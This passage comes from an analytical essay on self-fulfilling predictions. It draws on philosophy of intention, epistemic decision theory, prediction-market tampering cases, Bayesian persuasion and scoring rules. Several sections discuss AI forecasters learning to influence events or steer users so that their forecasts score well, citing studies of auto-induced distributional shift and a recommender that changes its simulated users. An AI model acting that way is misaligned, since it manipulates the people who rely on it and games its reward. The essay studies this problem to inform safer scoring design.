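Perdomo's result about forecasters who may randomise offers only limited help. If the speaker chose between 49% and 51% by tossing a coin, his forecasts would be accurate on average, because outbreaks would follow about half of them. But an outbreak would follow every forecast of 49% and no forecast of 51%. A listener who noticed this could predict outbreaks perfectly by treating 49% as a code for "outbreak".

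If a forecast is honest only when it remains accurate after it is announced, an epidemiologist who must give a single number may have no honest number to give. Staying silent doesn't help, since policymakers who hear no forecast presumably do nothing. Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting cases separately for each policy instead. They also mention that Bracher and colleagues (2021) forecast only over periods too short for new measures to affect the numbers much. This makes an accurate forecast possible, but it gives policymakers less warning.

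### Predictions and intentions

People often make statements that come true because they made them, and usually nobody finds this dishonest. If a woman tells a friend "I'll be at the station at six", she will be there partly because she said so. Her statement is about the future, but she hasn't worked out from evidence where she is likely to be.

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe examined this difference in *Intention* (1957), where she used "prediction" broadly enough to cover estimates of the future, expressions of intention and even orders. The wording alone doesn't show which of these a speaker is making. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses her example "I am going to fail this exam", which could be a weak student's estimate or a rebellious student's plan. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws the same contrast between two players who both expect to lose a match, one who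 predicts that she will lose and one who decides to throw it.

Anscombe distinguished estimates from expressions of intention by how the speaker justifies them. If a weak student says he is going to fail and someone asks why, he gives evidence, such as the number of lectures he missed. A rebellious student who says the same thing gives a reason for acting, such as wanting to leave university. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, if the question "Why?", asked as a request for a reason for acting, applies to what someone says she will do, she is expressing an intention and not merely predicting.

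An expression of intention can be false either because the speaker is lying about what she intends or because she fails to carry it out. A woman who promises to be at the station but misses her train has said something false without lying. Forecast scores record only whether the event happened, so she gets the same score as someone who made the same promise but never meant to come.

Suppose someone asks the newspaper's system why there will be a run on the bank. "Because the bank is short of cash" would be evidence for the forecast. But if the system reported that a run was certain because that report had the best expected score, the true answer would be that causing a run was a way to score well. That is a reason for acting, so by Anscombe's test the forecast is closer to an expression of intention, although readers take it for an estimate.

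A system that reported 90% might have a better excuse. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. On her account, the poisoning is then not intentional, even though he knows that he is causing it. The newspaper's system could likewise have foreseen the run and only been doing its job of reporting an accurate figure. That would fully explain the report if 90% were the only accurate figure, but 10% would have been accurate too, so something else must have determined the choice.

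A speaker can also use a prediction to avoid responsibility. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) discusses someone who decides not to call her mother because she predicts she would say something hurtful. The worry is that she treats her own future choices as facts about her situation, when she could call and be kind. A forecaster does much the same when he presents a run on the bank as an outside event, although his own forecast will cause it.

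### Promises, threats and central banks

A promise is usually honest even though it changes the probability of what it describes, because the speaker openly takes responsibility for making it true. This doesn't settle how confident the speaker should be. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, asks what people should believe when they decide or promise to do something they have evidence is difficult, such as quitting smoking or staying with someone for life. Suppose a smoker tells his doctor "I will never smoke again", knowing that most people who say this relapse. He seems to be ignoring the evidence if he believes what he says, but his promise seems insincere if he privately gives himself a 30% chance. Telling the doctor that he has a 30% chance of never smoking again might improve her forecast, but it would no longer be a promise.

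Threats are harder still to judge by outcomes, because a successful threat is never carried out. A landlord tells his tenant that he will evict her unless she pays by Friday, and she pays. Whether he was honest depends on what he would have done if she hadn't paid, and nobody will find out. The same was true of the warnings that the 405 Freeway would jam if motorists didn't stay away.

If a central bank says that it will keep its interest rate low for a year, it is announcing an intention, because it sets the rate itself. A statement that inflation will be 2% is harder to classify. Inflation depends partly on what firms and workers expect when they set prices and wages, so a trusted announcement of 2% helps to make itself true, and an announcement of 4% might do so too. But the bank usually has a public inflation target, so people can see what it has chosen and argue about it. The newspaper's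 system makes a similar choice among possible futures, but nobody has given it a target and its readers don't know that there was a choice.

The difference matters to listeners in practice. A depositor who thinks a run will happen anyway can only try to withdraw her money before everyone else. If she knew the newspaper was about to choose between 10% and 90%, she could ask it to print 10%. A statement that is "true because I said it" is therefore honest if the speaker presents it as a decision, but misleading if presented as a discovery.

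### Whether to believe what belief makes true

The philosopher David Velleman would not separate deciding from predicting so sharply. According to Holton's summary in *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks an intention is a self-fulfilling belief that one will do something because one believes one will. A man deciding what to have for lunch can say "I'll have soup" or "I'll have salad" and be right either way. Velleman calls this freedom to affirm either of two contradictory statements "epistemic freedom".

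*Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary epistemology* describes a more extreme case, in which a person will become a millionaire if and only if she believes that she will. Velleman holds that she may believe it. Her belief will be true, and since the evidence beforehand doesn't favour either answer, her desire for the money can decide which one she believes. By this reasoning, the newspaper's system could report 10% because a surviving bank is better than a failed one, or 90% if its developers had bet against the bank.

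Other philosophers doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs work this way. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an insomniac who stays awake because he believes he will. He knows the belief is keeping him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake, so Velleman's account must also require that a desire motivates the belief. The notes also present a puzzle from the philosopher Rae Langton, in which a card in a closed box is whatever colour you believe it is. It is not clear that anyone could form a belief about the card's colour on this basis, or would be right to.

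*Epistemic freedom revisited* (Antill 2018) gives a reason for this doubt. The would-be millionaire knows that if she believes she will be rich, her belief will be true. But this doesn't show that she will be rich, since the opposite belief would also be true if she held it. Antill argues that belief aims at what is true, not at acquiring a true belief, and that the would-be millionaire hasn't yet found out which of the two propositions is true. The forecaster is in the same position just before he speaks. His evidence supports "if I print 90%, the probability will be 90%", but not that the probability is 90%.

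In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes shows that one can accept part of Velleman's view without the rest. She compares three accounts of why our decisions seem free. All three say that people's evidence doesn't determine what they will decide, but only two, including Velleman's, also say that people may form beliefs that their evidence doesn't constrain. A forecaster can therefore accept that the future is open to his choice without claiming the right to report whichever future he prefers as a finding.

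### Greaves's cases

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013) asked what someone who cared only about accuracy should believe if the belief itself would change the facts. Konek and Levinstein analyse three of her cases in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence x that he will succeed. In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss prefers unconfident employees, so if her confidence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

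In *Imps*, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse nearby. If her confidence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. If she is certain the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, so her expected Brier loss is 0.25 for each and 2.5 in total. If she can convince herself that there is no child in front of her, she loses 1 for that mistake, but all ten children are then certain to come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her total loss is only 1.

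| Case | Beliefs with the lowest expected loss | Beliefs that fit the facts they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imps | No child here, and all ten will come out | A child here, and an even chance for each of the ten |

Greaves argued that if accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good, Emily should accept this bribe and deny what she can plainly see. Since that seems irrational, the case counts against the theory. Konek and Levinstein defend the theory by separating a state of belief from the act of adopting it, and they argue that rationality concerns the state. Adopting the false belief is the best act for someone who wants to be as accurate as possible. But once Emily holds it, she can tell that a different set of beliefs would fit the world better, so it is not the best state to be in.

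Konek and Levinstein base this on another of Anscombe's examples. A man shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Actions are good if they make the world fit our desires, and beliefs are good if they fit the world. A belief that makes itself true is accurate once it is true, but they give it no extra credit for causing this.

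The best act corresponds to the performatively optimal forecast, and a state that fits the facts it produces corresponds to a performatively stable one. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar connection between Greaves's work and their own. The distinction gives a good answer for Emily, but it allows Bob any degree of confidence, because each one fits the chance it creates.

It also helps a thinker more than it helps a speaker, because announcing something is always an act. Suppose Emily is blindfolded but can hear the child, and a guide tells her that no child is there. If she believes him, her total loss falls from 2.5 to 1. With equal weights on all eleven questions, this lie counts as honest under the formula for the listener's gain. With more weight on the question about the nearby child, it would no longer count as honest, but a larger summerhouse would then make it count as honest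 again.

### Three standards for self-fulfilling statements

The simplest standard, which Oesterheld and colleagues adopt, is that any fixed point counts as honest. If only one fixed point exists, the speaker has no choice to abuse. In the bank example, however, a forecast that ruins the bank counts as honest even though another accurate forecast would have saved it. In the Covid-19 example, no forecast counts as honest.

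A defender could fairly reply that causing a run is harmful but not dishonest if readers understand what is happening. But a reader who sees "90%" will probably conclude that the bank is in trouble and that a run would happen whatever the newspaper printed. She is right about the run but badly wrong about what would have happened otherwise. A predictive definition could count that second belief too, but nobody could score it against an actual event.

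Oesterheld and colleagues say that fixed points are not all that matters. They suggest using a system that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. Following this advice requires users to know how the world reacts to forecasts. In the paper's model, the forecaster knows the function f, but the people who rely on the forecaster do not.

A stricter standard requires the speaker to disclose that several accurate forecasts exist. The newspaper would have to print something like "the chance of a run is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which of these we tell you." Readers would then know that the danger came partly from the forecast. But they would react to the disclosure too, and the function f describes only their reactions to a single figure. Suppose some of them withdraw their money as a precaution, which makes the real probability 40%. The disclosure still correctly describes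 what would have followed from each single figure, but none of its three figures is now the actual probability of a run.

Scoring also discourages disclosure. Even if readers correctly worked out the new probability of 40%, their expected Brier loss would be 0.24, compared with 0.09 if the newspaper had printed only 90%. A system trained to improve its readers' forecasts would therefore learn to leave the disclosure out. The speaker could avoid the public reaction by disclosing the options privately to an editor or a regulator, who would then choose, or developers could let audited code choose. Either arrangement makes somebody accountable, but the public still receives a single figure without learning that it was chosen. Disclosing the options also requires the speaker to know much more, because checking that 10% is accurate requires knowing only how people would react to 10%, while finding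 every accurate forecast requires knowing how they would react to every figure.

The strictest standard accepts only statements whose truth doesn't depend on anyone hearing them. A forecaster who followed it would report what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong bases his "counterfactual oracle" on this idea. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), he argues that even a simple system that predicts the next item in a sequence could work this way, without a reward function. If the event has a definite probability without an announcement, such a forecast has only one correct answer, so the speaker doesn't determine what happens by choosing among accurate answers.

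However, a forecast of this kind may be wrong once people hear it. If the probability of a run would be 5% without any forecast, and the newspaper prints 5%, the real probability becomes 8.5%. That error is small, but in the Covid-19 example the forecast would be "100%" and no outbreak would follow. The forecast would still be useful, since it would give policymakers the reason to act. It would mislead only people who took it as a prediction of what would actually happen, so the speaker would have to say clearly that it described what would happen if nobody heard it.

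This standard would also forbid many harmless statements if it applied to all speech. For example, "We will meet at the station at six" is true only because the other person hears it and comes. The standard is more plausible if it covers only statements presented as estimates, while promises and plans are judged by Anscombe's test of whether the speaker really has the intention. A central bank forecasting inflation would then have to separate what it expects from what it is trying to bring about. It may be unable to do this if the forecast already assumes that people will believe it.

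## When making a prediction come true is manipulation

A forecaster's record can be accurate because he understands the world or because he has made the world match what he said. He can produce such a match by making a forecast that changes what people do, acting on the event himself, steering his listeners towards choices with predictable results, or tampering with the record of what happened. Influencing what happens is not always manipulation. For example, a doctor who warns a patient that she is at risk of diabetes hopes to change what happens, and the patient would usually thank him for it.

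### Four routes to an accurate record

Medicine offers a clear case of forecasts doing harm by changing what people do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital can harm patients by basing treatment on a model's predictions, even while the model continues to discriminate well. Good discrimination means that patients who die tend to have higher predicted risks than those who survive.

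Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients, and 40% of one group and 60% of the other die within a year. A model predicts exactly these figures. The hospital decides that treating the higher-risk group is futile and stops, and that group's death rate rises to 80%. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a random patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a random survivor, with ties counting as half. With the same predictions, this measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and the average Brier loss falls from 0.24 to 0.22. The model scores better on both measures because more patients died after the hospital stopped treating them.

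A calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicted that 60% would die and 80% did. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 80% and be perfectly calibrated, and the decision to stop treatment will seem justified. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has changed nothing. In lending, new data may not reveal the harm. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a lender that relies on a model may have data only on the loans it approved, so nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

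A forecaster can also act on the event after making the forecast. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) discussed this problem in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. They warned that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage.

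The incentive to sabotage a launch can be large even without a market. Suppose an engineer forecasts a 0.8 probability that the launch will be late, and her company pays her $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier loss. She earns $960 if the launch is late and $360 if it is on time, so she would gain $600 by delaying a launch that would otherwise be on time. Keeping her forecast secret would not remove this incentive, because she can delay the launch without anyone hearing the forecast.

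On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made some predictions come true in a harmless way. Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words people would say during the company's quarterly earnings call. According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the market was worth $84,000. Armstrong ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". DL News reported that he said he wanted to get the words in before the call ended, and that delighted bettors thanked him. He did this openly, but an executive who had secretly placed a bet could have won it in the same way.

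The third way to get an accurate record is to make the listener more predictable. Hudson (2025) argues in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to steer a decision-maker towards actions whose results are easier to predict. Suppose a navigation app is scored on how well it predicts arrival times. The motorway takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 40 minutes on the rest, while the ring road always takes 35. The best forecast for the motorway is 30 minutes, which is always wrong by 10. If the app sends everyone along the ring road, its forecasts are perfect, but the average journey is five minutes longer than it would be on the motorway.

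Hudson's own example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model forecasts exactly 70%, the unit withholds the care, 90% of these patients die, and the expected Brier loss is 0.13. If the model forecasts just above 70%, they get the care and only 20% die, so the expected loss is 0.41. As in the Covid-19 example, the forecast with the lowest expected loss prompts no action.

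Finally, a forecaster can tamper with the record. In April 2026 French police were investigating a suspected case at Charles de Gaulle Airport, where a sensor supplied the temperatures that Polymarket used to settle bets on the weather in Paris. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that an anonymous trader bet $119 that the temperature on 15 April would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit. The sensor recorded a sudden spike, and the trader made $21,398 in profit. That return corresponds to a market probability of about half a percent.

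Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that users had won bets on unexpected temperature spikes twice in one month, and that the national weather service had filed a formal complaint. An analytics firm found that no other weather station in the area had recorded one of the spikes, and that a trader's bet on it was 20 times larger than their usual ones. The trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Users of online forums suggested that someone had held a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer to the sensor. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, but that doesn't prevent someone else from tampering with the new one.

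If the suspicion is right, the weather in Paris never changed, and a forecast of a warm day was accurate only according to the record. At Coinbase, the chief executive did say the words. A forecast would get the same score in both cases, and also if the forecaster just knew more than other people. NPR mentions a trader suspected of insider trading who made more than $500,000, partly by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A winning bet doesn't show whether the winner predicted the event, had inside information, caused it or faked it.

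Some attacks on prediction markets don't make anyone's forecast come true. In *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, Allyn (2026) reported in August on a stunt with fake polls, which may not have been an attempt to rig the markets, and on growing worries about other attempts before the American midterm elections. A fake poll makes traders' forecasts worse, and anyone who knows it is fake can profit by betting against them. It would help a forecast come true only if voters also believed the poll and changed their votes.

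### A prosecutor who only chooses the tests

In most of these cases somebody ends up with a false belief or a false record, but influence is possible without either. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe the probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.3. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows all of this, including his motive.

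Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that is always positive for guilty defendants and is also positive for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test positive, but so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who tests positive is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

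He can't get any more convictions than this. If one more innocent defendant tested positive, the probability of guilt after a positive result would fall to 30/61, or about 0.49, and she would acquit everyone. A rational judge's probabilities after the test must also average to the 0.3 she started with, and here 60% of defendants get 0.5 and 40% get 0. But the prosecutor can choose how those probabilities are spread, and he does so to make as many defendants as possible just reach the threshold.

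| Investigation | Convictions | Judge's expected Brier loss | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.21 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 0.15 | 70% |
| One that reveals the truth | 30% | 0 | 100% |

The prosecutor's test improves the judge's forecasts. Her expected Brier loss falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so his report counts as honest under the predictive definition when the baseline is silence. But she still gets 30 of every 100 verdicts wrong, now by convicting innocent people instead of freeing guilty ones. If the prosecutor had predicted at the start of the year that she would convict most defendants, he could have made that come true without saying anything false, even though both of them know that most defendants are innocent.

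The Brier loss doesn't capture this because it depends only on her probabilities. Moving her from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the verdict and moving her to 0.49 doesn't, but both change the score by almost the same amount. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can generally gain whenever the listener would not already do what he wants and a slight change in her beliefs would not change her action. Bad news then doesn't hurt him. For example, a negative test makes the judge surer that a defendant is innocent, but she would have acquitted him anyway.

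The result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort what he finds. With that assumption, Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbyists who choose which studies to fund and sellers who choose what information to give customers. An AI adviser that decides which facts to look up for a user would be in a similar position, as long as the user knew how it chose them and it reported everything it found.

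### Tests for manipulation

The prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge under the most common definitions of manipulation, because he hides nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Carroll and colleagues, whose definition Tarsney discusses, similarly require that a system act as if it had an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly.

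Tarsney objects that manipulation doesn't require secrecy, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know exactly what kind of message they are seeing. The courtroom example supports him in one respect, because disclosure, the obvious remedy for secret influence, would change nothing since the judge already knows everything the prosecutor could disclose.

Other definitions focus on how the listener reasons. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by chatbots, counts influence as manipulation only if it is covert and "interferes with, overrides, or bypasses" rational deliberation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about his goals and the listener accepts only evidence that survives her scrutiny. By this standard, the prosecutor persuades the judge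 rationally, since she does her calculations perfectly.

Tarsney objects that such definitions depend on the process of influence instead of its result. An adviser so trustworthy that people follow its advice without thinking bypasses their deliberation, but may lead them to exactly the choices they would make on reflection. He therefore judges manipulation by the choices the listener would endorse after studying the public information, just as he judges deception by the beliefs she would endorse.

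By this criterion, the prosecutor's conduct also doesn't count as manipulation. Compared with no investigation, the test he orders changes 60 of every 100 verdicts, making 30 right and 30 wrong. It therefore doesn't tend to make the judge's verdicts worse, even as assessed by someone who knows the truth. More study wouldn't help the judge either, because the tests that the prosecutor never ordered left no records to study. The answer would be different if he failed to mention a public record that cleared an innocent defendant, because the judge would reject that conviction as soon as she saw the record.

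The remaining possibility is to look at why the speaker chose the message. By Ward and colleagues' test, the prosecutor intends to influence the judge, because he would be willing to order different tests if he were sure of the convictions anyway. But a doctor who chooses his words carefully to persuade a patient to stop smoking also intends to influence her, and few people would call that manipulation.

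A narrower version of the test is whether the speaker would choose a different message if the only change were that he gained nothing from the listener's choice. A prosecutor who had nothing to gain from convictions, and wanted only to inform the judge, would order the most revealing tests he could afford. The doctor would say much the same as before. For forecasts, this version keeps the forecast's effect on the event but removes any reward for influencing it. The mayor in the earlier traffic example would then forecast 0.6 instead of 0.575, because he would no longer gain by bringing more cars onto the road.

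| Question | Prosecutor | Navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden from the listener? | No | Yes |
| Does it bypass or damage her reasoning? | No | Perhaps, if she follows the app without thinking |
| Would she reject the result if fully informed? | Half the changed verdicts | Yes, if she cares about her average journey time |
| Would the speaker choose differently with nothing to gain from her choice? | Yes | Yes |

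The last question gives the most convincing answer in both cases, but it has two weaknesses. Answering it requires knowing the speaker's alternatives, since a prosecutor who could afford only one crude test would have done nothing wrong by using it. It also doesn't help when several forecasts would be accurate, as in the bank run example, because removing the reward still leaves the forecaster to choose among them.

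Forecasts are also meant to have some influence. Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute over whether forecasters should welcome the effects of their predictions or correct for them. The philosopher Khosrowi finds neither policy satisfactory. Forecasters who welcome the effects may let their values shape their models until nobody trusts them, while those who always correct for the effects may give up benefits such as preventing a disease with a warning.

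Detecting manipulation in practice requires measuring choices as well as forecasts. Tarsney describes how evaluators could record what people choose without an AI system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse after studying the question at length. He considers this unrealistic on a large scale, because testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work and developers can easily produce many variants. Scoring forecasts takes far less work, which helps explain why developers would use it even though it misses cases like the prosecutor and the navigation app.

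### How people respond to predictions about themselves

The courtroom example assumes a perfectly rational listener. Experiments with real people suggest that a prediction can change their behaviour before they know what was predicted. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 participants, based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's paradox. A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers tell her that an AI system has already predicted her choice, and that Box B contains $3 only if the system predicted she would take Box B alone. Her choice cannot change what is in Box B, so taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking only Box B.

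In the first study, 41% of participants nevertheless took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in it. In the second, 45% took only Box B when the supposed predictor was an AI system they didn't interact with, 42% when it was a chatbot that first asked them personal questions, and 15.3% when the contents were drawn at random. Across the two studies, the odds of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high with a supposed prediction as with a random process (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), although no AI system predicted anything in any of the studies.

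How much participants lost depended on the fixed prediction. Someone who takes only Box B gets $3 instead of $4 if the box is always full, and nothing instead of $1 if it is always empty. With about 43% of participants taking only Box B, average earnings fall by 10.7% when it is always full and 42.9% when it is always empty, the limits of the range that Naito and Shirado report.

They attribute the effect to people treating their own choice as evidence of what the system predicted. A participant who thinks "if I take only Box B, the system will have foreseen it" expects to find $3 there. This reasoning can be rational on some theories of choice, but only if the system is accurate enough. If the system is right with probability a whichever choice she makes, her expected payoff is 3a dollars from Box B alone and 4 − 3a dollars from both boxes, so taking only Box B is better only when a is above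 two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI system's accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, and the estimates of those who gave up the dollar didn't differ significantly from the others', so belief in the system's accuracy doesn't explain who gave it up.

The effect isn't specific to AI. In the third study, participants read about hypothetical decisions. For example, they chose whether to go to another job interview after a company had already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of what they would do. Participants chose the option equivalent to taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did.

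In the fourth study, 201 participants faced the same choice five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the "AI" always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, that they would take both boxes. The predictions were arbitrary, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

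The increase came from the group for which the system always predicted "both". Box B was empty in every round for this group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing. Participants learned to take both boxes, and by the last round only 30.6% took Box B alone, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time. They didn't need to trust the system to learn this, and their average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout. The prediction came true because it determined the payoffs. Similarly, in the job scenario, if the company refuses to hire anyone it expects to interview elsewhere, it gives those candidates a good reason to interview elsewhere.

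In the experiment *Honest Lies*, participants predicted the results of die rolls, and a proper scoring rule determined their pay. They then reported the results themselves, so they could misreport them. A participant who planned to cheat could forecast one number with certainty, report that number whatever came up, and earn the maximum.

Participants cheated when they reported the rolls, but they mostly didn't bias their forecasts to prepare for it. About 95% were willing to give up some money to look honest, while only 44% showed that they valued honesty for its own sake. Those who had made themselves look honest then cheated as much as they could. Most of the restraint therefore seems to have come from wanting to look honest. That motive is strong with a die roll, because anyone who is certain of the result looks like a cheat, but a confident forecast about a product launch doesn't raise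 the same suspicion. A trained AI system would have a similar reason for restraint only if its training penalised suspicious forecasts, and it might then learn to influence events in less obvious ways.

### Whether training finds the incentive

A system trained on a score that rewards influence won't necessarily seek influence. Developers usually train forecasting models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its loss on recorded outcomes. The calculation treats those outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed them. In the intensive care example, Hudson notes that gradient descent would not settle on the harmful forecast of 70%. If the model forecasts 90%, patients get extra care and few die, so training lowers the forecast. Once it falls to 70%, the unit withholds that care, most patients die, and training raises the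 forecast again.

Hudson lists four ways in which a system might still come to exploit its influence.

- The model may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Its developers may have designed it to do this, or it may have learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent may select among models. For instance, developers may copy the most successful ones, or customers may abandon forecasting companies with worse records.
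- A model trained only on historical data may move to a setting where it can influence outcomes, and continue to pursue a good score there.
- Developers may build powerful models by some method that doesn't use gradients at all.

Selecting systems by their forecasting loss can favor exaggeration even if nobody wants influence and no system represents its effect on the world. In the earlier example, where the fixed point is 0.7 and the strength of influence α is 0.4, an accurate forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.210, and one that always claims certainty has 0.180. Suppose a company runs both systems in separate towns, where each affects only its own events, and keeps whichever has the lower total loss. After 100 independent forecasts from each, the company would keep the exaggerating system about three times in four, and after 1,000, about 99 times in 100. With α at 0.2, however,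 even the best exaggeration reduces the expected loss so little that the company would need more than 60,000 forecasts from each system to select the exaggerating one as reliably as it would after 1,000 with α at 0.4.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the selection route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The title refers to a learning system changing the data it will later receive. In their simplest test, an action lowers a system's reward now but raises it at the next step, so a system trained to maximize only its immediate reward should avoid it. They then added population-based training, which trains several systems side by side and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some systems then learned to take the action, because those that had raised their own later rewards were less likely to be replaced. Q-learning, a standard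 reinforcement learning method, also failed the test in some cases without any such selection.

They also built a simulated news service in which a system predicts which articles users will click on. Strong versions of the outer selection process improved the system's results partly by changing the simulated users. This is the navigation app's strategy, and nothing in the model's own training objective rewarded it.

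These experiments used small systems in environments designed to reveal the effect. Hudson has since trained models in another toy environment, where some learned manipulative behaviour, which training with a different objective then removed. Neither study measures how often the problem would arise in a large language model whose forecasts real people act on. The experiments do refute the idea that a system is safe just because its immediate objective ignores the future.

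How developers collect their scores also matters. A model trained only on settled questions, like Band and colleagues' trivia, can't practise influencing outcomes. A model can practise this if its developer releases forecasts, waits for the events and then rewards the forecasts that scored well, because forecasts that changed events in ways that improved their scores earn more reward. But training on settled questions doesn't determine what a model will do when it first makes forecasts that people act on, the situation Hudson's third pathway describes.

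## Scoring rules designed for speakers with influence

A developer who can't remove a speaker's influence might still find a score that doesn't reward the speaker for using it. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) reviews work on forecasts that guide a choice between actions. In that work, researchers found only partial workarounds with one forecaster and then turned to scoring two jointly. For one speaker who announces one forecast, researchers have proposed steeper scoring rules, audits, and a score that leaves out the entropy.

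### Exponential rules

Under a strictly proper rule, the error in a speaker's best report is his influence times his stake, divided by the curvature of the rule. No useful rule can make the stake zero everywhere, but a rule can keep it small relative to the curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues do this for yes-or-no questions with an exponential function. In the earlier notation, the expected score of an accurate report is:

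V(p) = e^(Kp) / K

The scorer chooses K. The stake is then e^(Kp) and the curvature is K times the stake, so the ratio of stake to curvature is 1/K at every probability. If the slope of the influence function never exceeds L, the best report is wrong by at most L/K, which the scorer can make as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

The speaker from the earlier example, whose influence α is 0.4 and whose fixed point is 0.7, claims certainty under the Brier score and is wrong by 18 percentage points. Under the exponential rule with K = 20, he reports 0.733, the real probability becomes 0.713, and he is wrong by two points. With K = 40, he is wrong by one point.

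The scorer only needs to know a limit on the slope of the influence function, not the function itself. If she sets the limit at half its real value, the error can be twice as large as she planned. If people react abruptly, as when a government imposes social distancing at a threshold, the slope has no limit and no K is large enough.

The drawback is that the penalties become very unequal. The table shows how much a forecaster without influence would lose by overstating the real probability by five percentage points. Each column is scaled so that this mistake costs $1 at even odds.

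| Real probability | Brier score | Exponential, K = 20 | Exponential, K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 | $0.0003 | $0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 0.9 | $1 | $2,981 | $8.9 million |

Few clients could afford the mistakes at the top of the scale, while those at the bottom would matter to few forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues expect a similar problem in training, where an AI system might learn to forecast much worse at probabilities that the rule gives little weight.

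A different rule can't avoid this, because the curvature is the rate at which the stake grows. To stay small relative to the curvature, the stake has to grow fast relative to its own size. It can be zero at one probability, but it has to grow exponentially on either side. A symmetric rule could put that point at even odds, but with K = 20 the penalty for the five-point mistake would still be about 2,400 times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5.

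Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with a tight enough guarantee has this defect, even if we consider only probabilities between 25% and 75%. Their lower bound on how unequal the penalties must be is loose. With L at 0.4, it puts no constraint on a rule that allows errors of one point, but if a rule allows only a tenth of a point, some penalties in that range must be at least 3.7 million times as large as others.

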